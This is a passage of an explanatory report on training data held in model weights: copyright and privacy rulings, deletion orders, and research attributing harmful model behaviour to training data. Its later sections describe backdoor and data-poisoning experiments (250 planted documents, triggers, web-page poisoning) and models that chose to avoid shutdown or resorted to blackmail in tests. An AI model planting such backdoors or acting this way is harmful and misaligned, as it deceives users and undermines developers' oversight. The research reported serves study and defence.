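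The court found that the weights of two versions of the model, 4 and 4o, contained the lyrics in reproducible form. It inferred this from the outputs, because the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the probabilities of the tokens in memorised text were often close to 100%. The court considered it irrelevant that the model held the lyrics only as probabilities, since EU law covers reproduction in any form.

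OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out. They may keep the copies only as long as the analysis requires. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court applied the exception to creating the training data but not to training the model. The court's view was that a lyric that stays in the weights no longer serves any analysis.

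The injunction requires OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

### Stable Diffusion in the High Court

A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. The picture agency Getty Images had dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Its remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the model was such a copy because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

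The judge in Getty's case against Stability AI accepted that an intangible thing such as software could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that the weights of Stable Diffusion "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". According to the judge, exposure to the photographs had changed the weights, but the result was a set of learned patterns and features. The judge also described the effect of any single image on the weights as limited.

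The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA showed that the model output lyrics, whereas Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy because of how it was made, even if it stored no photographs. Getty did show that Stable Diffusion had sometimes produced its watermark, and won a limited trade mark ruling on that basis, but the watermark appears on a great many photographs, so reproducing it does not amount to copying any one of them. Researchers have extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion, so the finding that the weights never stored a copy may not hold for every image in the training set.

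In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge said this had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. If Getty wins, a UK claimant would only need to prove that the developer copied the work to make the model, and would no longer need evidence that anything persists in the weights.

### Suno and the EU Court of Justice

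The Munich court extended its reasoning to music in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the song generator Suno over six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists four infringements: copying for training in the United States, memorisation in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. The court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, which discards some detail but still counts as a copy. It also found that Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to get the songs and therefore lacked lawful access to them. Suno must pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026).

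The court treated training and memorisation as separate infringements, so its finding about training would stand even if Suno's model had memorised nothing.

The EU's highest court has yet to rule on generative AI. Its first case on the subject, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a Hungarian publisher whose news articles Google's Gemini chatbot allegedly used in its answers. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, proposed that the court decline to answer the questions about training. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and the publisher's right covers "online use" of a press publication, which does not include training. Szpunar added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal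 de Justicia*, 2026).

That is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's view that the exception ends before training begins. But *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) does not bind the judges, and it calls some of its views on these hypothetical questions provisional. Its main advice concerns articles that Gemini retrieves while answering. For these, infringement would depend on how the chatbot got the article and whether the answer recognisably reuses its wording, so the contents of the weights would not matter.

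### Memorisation in US copyright law

No US court has decided whether a model's weights are a copy of a work it trained on. In *Bartz*, the judge assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had kept compressed copies of the books, and still found that the training was fair use. The authors suing Anthropic had not alleged that any copied text reached users. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, tests had got Meta's models to produce no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, so the court had little memorisation to consider. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against fair use in a case about a legal search tool, but distinguished that tool from generative AI, as The Rio Times reported.

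Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict how courts will decide whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work. Lemley is a law professor who has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases, and Cooper is a computer scientist. Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. Weights are stable, but it is unclear whether a novel is already in them or comes into being when the model writes it out. A word processor can produce any novel without containing one, because the user has to type the words, whereas a compressed image file contains a photograph even though it looks nothing like one.

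Lemley and Cooper expect courts to say that a model contains a work if the work is fairly easy to extract. By that test, one model can contain some of the books it was trained on and not others. Given any 50 tokens of the first *Harry Potter* book, Llama 3.1 70B has a more than 95% chance of producing the next 50. Lemley and Cooper could generate nearly the whole book from a short opening prompt by searching for the most probable continuation. The same procedure did not reproduce Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although Meta had trained the model on it. The output named the book's hero but did not follow its wording.

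The hard cases lie between these two. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of producing a passage each time someone gives it the preceding words. It would take about 2,300 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing the passage. Yet 0.1% is far too high to be a coincidence, since the probabilities for comparable books published after the model's training were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. Cooper and Grimmelmann had proposed that the probability need only be high enough to rule out coincidence, and 0.1% easily meets that test. Lemley and Cooper now think that meeting it establishes memorisation but not necessarily a copy in the legal sense. They argue that if the passage appears only once in a thousand attempts, the model holds ingredients for it rather than the passage itself.

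Ease of extraction also depends on the software used to generate text. A passage with a probability of 0.1% may still be more probable than any other continuation of the same length. A program that searches for the most probable continuation could then return it every time, while one that picks words at random according to the model's probabilities would return it about once in a thousand attempts. Both programs use the same weights, so a test based on ease of extraction has to specify the method.

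Such tests also take a lot of processor time. Cooper, Lemley and others used more than a year of it to test Llama models on about 0.1% of the books in Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta used for training. At that rate, testing the whole collection would take more than a thousand years of processor time. An author could check a single work, but a developer could hardly check every work in its training set.

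If a court found a copy in the weights, the model would infringe copyright even if it never produced the text, unless a defence applied. Every download of an open-weight model would make another copy, so companies that publish their weights could owe more than those that keep them private. Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and *The New York Times* has asked for this in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft. But the copy might still be fair use, or a court might disregard it because it is too hard to extract. Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule based on what the model outputs. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the legal blog IPKat, similarly argues that a copy exists only if people can perceive it through normal use, which would exclude text that appears only after special fine-tuning.

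### Personal data in the weights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Whoever holds such a model has duties towards the people concerned. Even if the model is anonymous, the regulation still applies to the training data and to personal information that users enter or receive.

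In a July 2024 discussion paper, the data-protection commissioner of the German state of Hamburg argued that large language models store no personal data. The commissioner reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and keeps only statistical relations between them, so no information about a particular person remains. Even extracting personal details from a model would not prove that it stores them. Under this interpretation, people could ask a company to correct or delete what its chatbot says about them, but they would have no such rights over the model's weights. Unlawful training also would not make later use of the model unlawful.

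In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, held in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

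Under the Board's approach, the plumber's data is in the weights if the model can reproduce the plumber's phone number in response to a reasonably likely prompt. Under Hamburg's approach, the number is personal data only in the chatbot's answer. The Pythia model that reproduced some people's phone numbers and email addresses would probably not count as anonymous under the Board's approach, although an ordinary user might not have the researchers' exact prompts.

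The Board expects the developer to supply evidence that the model is anonymous, including records of how it selected and cleaned the data and how the model withstood attempts to extract that data. Failed attacks are weak evidence of anonymity, because a later method may succeed. In a copyright case, however, the author usually has to prove that a copy exists.

California has taken a position similar to the Board's. A 2024 amendment to its privacy law, AB 1008, specifies that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

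The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, such as when a company processed it unlawfully. Deleting a name from the training set does not change a model that has already trained on it. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. Such a filter suppresses an answer without erasing anything from the weights. If the weights hold personal data, a filter alone seems to fall short of erasure, but the Board's opinion does not set out a test for removing one person's data from a trained model.

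### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has required companies to delete whole models. Under a 2021 settlement, the photo-storage company Everalbum had to delete customers' pictures that it had used without proper consent to develop face recognition, along with any models or algorithms developed with them. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. A 2023 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models derived "in whole or in part" from certain face images.

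The purpose is to stop a company from keeping the benefit of data it should not have had. The FTC therefore needs records of which data went into which model and does not have to show that the model can reproduce a face or a child's weight.

These cases involved specialised systems, which a company can rebuild from other data. A large language model might train on trillions of tokens that include only a few unlawful documents. Deleting the whole model would remove far more than the benefit of those documents, so a court or regulator might well consider it disproportionate. European authorities could face the same decision, because the Board's opinion allows them to order a model deleted if lesser measures are not enough.

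### If the model forgets

The rules differ most in what happens when a model no longer retains the data. The table sets out the likely position under each.

| Rule | Evidence needed about the weights | Effect if the data is truly gone |
|---|---|---|
| Original copying, as in the Anthropic settlement | None | The duty remains |
| Stored copy, under the Munich rulings | The model can reproduce protected parts of the work | The duty not to store it ends, but damages for the past remain |
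| Infringing copy, under the Getty ruling | The weights contain a copy | Later dealings in the model no longer infringe |
| Copy under US law, as Lemley and Cooper read it | The work is fairly easy to extract | The new version is no longer a copy |
| GDPR, under the Board's opinion | A more than insignificant chance of obtaining personal data | Duties attached to the weights end |
| FTC deletion orders | None, beyond proof that the model derives from the data | The duty remains |

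Under the Getty judgment, a model would stop being an infringing copy once it no longer contained the copy, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*. Under the Board's opinion, if a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect the model's later use, as long as that use involves no personal data. The authority can still punish the original violation.

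A developer would have to prove that the data is gone, and ordinary use of the model doesn't reliably show this. Instruction tuning hid most of the book text that Llama-3.1-405B had memorised, and fine-tuning on other novels then brought much of it back. Someone testing the instruction-tuned version with simple requests might have concluded that the duty had lapsed. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, a developer could object that the test was not run on the model it sells, even though the recovered text must have come from pretraining.

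A claimant who proved that one version of a model contained a song would have to test the next version too, unless the court's order covered later versions. If the developer trained a new model on the old one's outputs, the new model might well not contain the song, and a duty based on storage would then not apply to it. An order covering anything derived "in whole or in part" from the original data might still apply, although the FTC's face-recognition and children's data cases did not depend on that question.

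Duties based on storage also favour some authors over others. A bestseller that appears all over the web is more likely to leave a copy in the weights than an obscure novel, even if the model learned something useful from both. If the novel can't be found in the model, the novelist has no claim to lasting payment under such a rule, but can still sue over the original copying where the law allows it.

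## Responsibility for harmful outputs traced to training data

Copyright and privacy duties protect people whose works or personal details were used to train a model. A model can also harm people who had nothing to do with its training data. Suppose a developer buys medical questions and answers from several suppliers to train a chatbot, and the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. Someone who blames the data might mean that bad answers in the data caused the advice, that one supplier's answers caused it, or that the supplier or the developer should be held responsible for the harm.

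Researchers can test whether bad answers in the training data caused a model's harmful behaviour by training the model with and without them. To test whether one supplier's answers caused it, they have to change that supplier's data and keep everyone else's the same. But no training experiment can establish who is responsible, because that also depends on who had a duty to prevent the harm, what they knew and what they could have done. A supplier may have caused the behaviour through an innocent mistake, and a developer may be at fault for releasing a model without testing it, regardless of who wrote the answers.

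### Training with and without a whole class of data

The strongest causal evidence comes from removing a whole class of text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology text that might help someone develop a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which was 8–9% of the documents. To keep the amount of training equal across all models, they trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text again.

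The researchers measured knowledge with harmless questions on related biology. They first removed questions that a model could guess from the answer options alone, because picking the longest of the four options was right 46% of the time on the original test. When models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to reduce their general abilities.

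The filtered models also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. That is more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid those safeguards but not the effect of filtering, so the knowledge was probably missing rather than suppressed. The filtered models could still answer questions if the prompt included a passage with the answer. A harmful answer from a chatbot that searches the web may therefore come from a retrieved page rather than from training.

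Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical tokens. At the largest size, the model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. The model trained without medical tokens matched an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. Both effects grew with model size. The gap between them suggests that models learn a lot of medicine from fragments in documents about other things, so a supplier of general text may also have contributed to a model's medical ability.

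Filtering does not always work this well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a case in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Developers often do not publish how much data they removed, so it is hard for outsiders to explain such differences.

Knowledge may also be easier to remove than a behavioral tendency such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas toxicity does not depend on precise knowledge. They cite two studies in which removing toxic or harmful text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers, even after safety training.

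*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied one such tendency by changing the text about AI in models' training data. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on four versions of a corpus, then asked each model to choose between a safe action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. The added documents, about 1% of the data, described AI systems in situations like those in one set of questions. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

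| Change to the training data | Questions related to the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the scores of 40–51% may reflect near-random choice more than a harmful tendency. Only one model was trained on each version of the corpus, so variation between training runs could explain some of the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain the fall from 45% to 9%.

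Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same fine-tuning to make them helpful and safe. With a prompt that asked for good behaviour, the model trained on added text about well-behaved AI still chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the unchanged corpus. The model trained on added text about misbehaving AI now also did better than the unchanged-corpus model. The text about misbehaving AI therefore seemed slightly harmful before fine-tuning and beneficial after it, so anyone claiming that it caused harm has to specify which version of the model they mean.

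### How long planted data keep their effect

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor that made a model write gibberish, while 100 were not. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the result held at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, but nothing else in the corpus taught the model anything about the trigger.

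The experiment is weaker evidence that planted data have a lasting effect. The researchers scattered the documents at random through training, so on average only 1/251 of the run came after the last one. For the largest model, that was about 1 billion of 260 billion tokens.

In a separate test of persistence, researchers planted a backdoor in a Pythia model of 6.9 billion weights that made it switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the planted text into the earlier data. They compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule, but they suggest that enough clean training may eventually remove some backdoors.

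Whether backdoors survive safety training is less clear. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites Souly and colleagues as evidence that they do, but Souly and colleagues say they did not test this and describe earlier findings as inconclusive. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor inserted during pretraining, which made models produce gibberish, survived two common kinds of fine-tuning. However, their models had at most 7 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on relatively little data. Hubinger and colleagues found the same year that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, but they inserted the backdoors after pretraining.

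Souly and colleagues also planted examples in fine-tuning data, which developers often get from outside contractors. Again, the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A contractor who supplies a small part of a large dataset could therefore do serious damage.

### Tracing harmful behaviour to individual examples

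Investigators can easily search training data for a planted trigger once they know it, but most unwanted behaviour has no such marker. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Ordinary influence scores measure a training example's effect on particular words, and those words may have little to do with why an answer is harmful. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) examined a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary scores pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax and cooking.

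Kowal and colleagues instead measure influence on a concept. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", and define f(x; θ) as how strongly the activity on an input *x* points that way. The score for a training example *z* is then

concept influence = −(1/n) · ∇f(x; θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂)

This is the influence formula with the concept in place of the query's loss. The minus sign makes the score positive when more weight on *z* would strengthen the concept.

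On four fine-tuning datasets that were half harmful and half harmless, removing the examples that concept influence scored highest and fine-tuning again substantially reduced the harmful trait. Concept influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four. With real conversations from the OpenAssistant project, fine-tuning on everything raised a model's harmfulness score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. A faster method based on the same kind of direction selected the safest 5% of the data, and fine-tuning on only that portion kept the increase to 0.3 points with no loss in the ability to follow instructions. This is a good way to build a dataset, but it shows little about which of the other examples caused the harm.

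Reading training examples can work better than calculating their influence. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They used several methods to choose 6,000 examples for removal, then fine-tuned the model again.

| How they chose the examples | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
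|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in the model's internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier applied to internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| Another language model reading each example | 97% | 0.0% |

Removal eliminated the behaviour here because a reader could recognise nearly all of the bad advice. Rosser and Lee had much less success with seven behaviours that a small OLMo 3 model learned from ordinary fine-tuning data. For most of them, removing the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples worked no better than removing examples at random. Removing 10% of the data did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid, even though less than 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern". Removal reliably weakened only one behaviour, refusing harmful requests.

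When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, many of the same behaviours appeared anyway. They suspect that the model had already learned these behaviours as part of an assistant's manner, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings them out. They used a small sample of the data and trained only added weights, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers written by another Gemini model. The trained model often doubted that the year was 2026, and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Removing the 7% or so of prompts that led to answers about dates had almost no effect on the doubts, but keeping those prompts and using answers from other companies' models removed them. Both results also held for blackmail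 and the 5% of prompts that involved role-play. Both traits therefore came largely from the developer's choice of which model wrote the answers.

Some harmful data look harmless even to a careful reader. Subliminal learning can pass on misalignment as well as a preference for an animal, and Anthropic found that it still does so after researchers remove numbers with negative associations, such as 666. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that filtering with EK-FAC, an attribution method, worked when the hidden trait was a preference for dogs but was unreliable overall.

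### How much harm one supplier's data caused

If all the fine-tuning data are harmful, even good influence scores identify only the worst examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Removing the fifth of the examples scored as most influential lowered this to about 40%, removing the fifth scored as least influential raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth barely changed it. The scores therefore distinguished more influential examples from less influential ones, but most of the misalignment remained after the most influential fifth was removed.

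Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, was enough to produce roughly the full rate of misalignment. If 20 suppliers had each provided 5% of the advice, any of them could have caused the problem alone, and leaving out any one of them would have changed little. This redundancy makes it hard to blame a single supplier, for the same reason that it is hard to credit one of many authors.

The answer also depends on what replaces the supplier's data. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on equal amounts of bad medical advice and harmless conversation. Epifano then chose some of the bad answers at random and either deleted them or replaced them with correct answers to the same questions. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, averaged over three training runs.

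| Share of the bad answers changed | After deletion | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Suppose one supplier provided a quarter of the bad answers. Its data raised the misalignment rate by 1.7 percentage points (6% of the total) compared with delivering nothing, and by 9 points (32% of the total) compared with delivering correct answers. Both figures are correct, but if the supplier had promised accurate answers, the second comparison seems fairer.

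Part of the difference arises because deleting a quarter of the bad answers lowered their share of the training data only from 50% to 43%, while correcting them lowered it to 37.5%. The correct answers also seem to have helped in their own right, as the model gave better medical advice after correction than after deletion.

### Why a developer can be answerable without attribution

A developer chooses the data, trains and tests the model, and decides to release it. Someone harmed by the model could hold the developer responsible for those decisions without tracing the output to any document, just as a customer with food poisoning can complain to the restaurant without finding out which farm supplied the lettuce. The relevant evidence is what the developer knew about its data, which tests it ran and what it did about the results.

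The experiments strengthen this argument. They find the clearest causal effects at the level of the whole mixture, which developers control. Developers can also act on the mixture with a reasonable amount of computation, since the classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used to check suspicious documents took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

A data supplier may be unable to predict how its data will affect a model, and only the developer can test the finished model. Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential examples of bad advice differed from one model to another. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, later fine-tuning reversed the apparent effect of adding text about misbehaving AI.

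Even a careful developer might miss a backdoor in testing, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. That developer has a reasonable defence if responsibility depends on fault. If it depends on having put the model into use, the developer would still have to compensate the victim, and might then try to recover the money from whoever planted the data. Choosing between these rules is a legal and political decision that better attribution would not settle.

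A model may also have more than one developer, as when a company fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own data and sells the result. Comparing the two versions can often show who introduced the behaviour, without influence scores. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* gives an example from the open model OLMo 2. The model refused harmful requests that included a formatting instruction before a stage of training on preferred and rejected answers, but complied with them afterwards. If a different company had carried out that stage, the comparison would have pointed to that company. The comparison could still mislead if the original model contained a hidden backdoor that the later training only exposed.

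### Where tracing still matters

Tracing is essential in cases of sabotage, because the saboteur may be someone other than the developer or a contracted supplier. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows text injected into public web pages through the crawling and filtering that produce a training set. Nobody sold those pages to the developer, so there is no contract to enforce. An investigator would have to find the planted text in the training data, then use the website's records to identify who put it there. Retraining without the text could confirm its effect, but the investigator would have to remove all the planted documents together. If 250 are enough to create a backdoor and a saboteur planted 500, a model retrained without half of them would still have the backdoor.

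Responsibility for illegal material depends mainly on whether the dataset contains it and where it came from. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies that found abusive material in training datasets. A developer that holds an illegal image can't excuse itself by showing that the image had no measurable influence on the model. Influence matters more when deciding what to do about a model already trained on such material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that image generators trained on pictures of nudity can be misused to create intimate images of people without their consent, and that ability may not depend on any one picture.

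Contracts between suppliers and developers can make much of the tracing unnecessary. A supplier might give a warranty, a contractual promise that its data contain no illegal material and at most 1% wrong answers. The developer can prove a breach by inspecting the data, without showing that the wrong answers changed the model. If the developer wants compensation for harm the model caused, it may also have to show how much of that harm came from the breach. That estimate could differ greatly depending on whether the model is compared with one trained without the wrong answers or one trained on corrected answers. A contract that fixes the compensation in advance would avoid this dispute. All of this requires the developer to record which supplier provided each example.

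To repair a misaligned model, a developer may need to know only what kind of data caused the problem, not which examples. Epifano gave models that were already misaligned a short round of further training. Training on corrected medical answers reduced misalignment by 12.5 percentage points more than the same amount of training on general conversations. Corrections to other medical questions worked about as well as corrections to the questions that had caused the misalignment. But Epifano notes that earlier researchers, after a similar experiment, suggested this kind of repair may only suppress the behaviour, so the developer would have to test the model again after any later fine-tuning.
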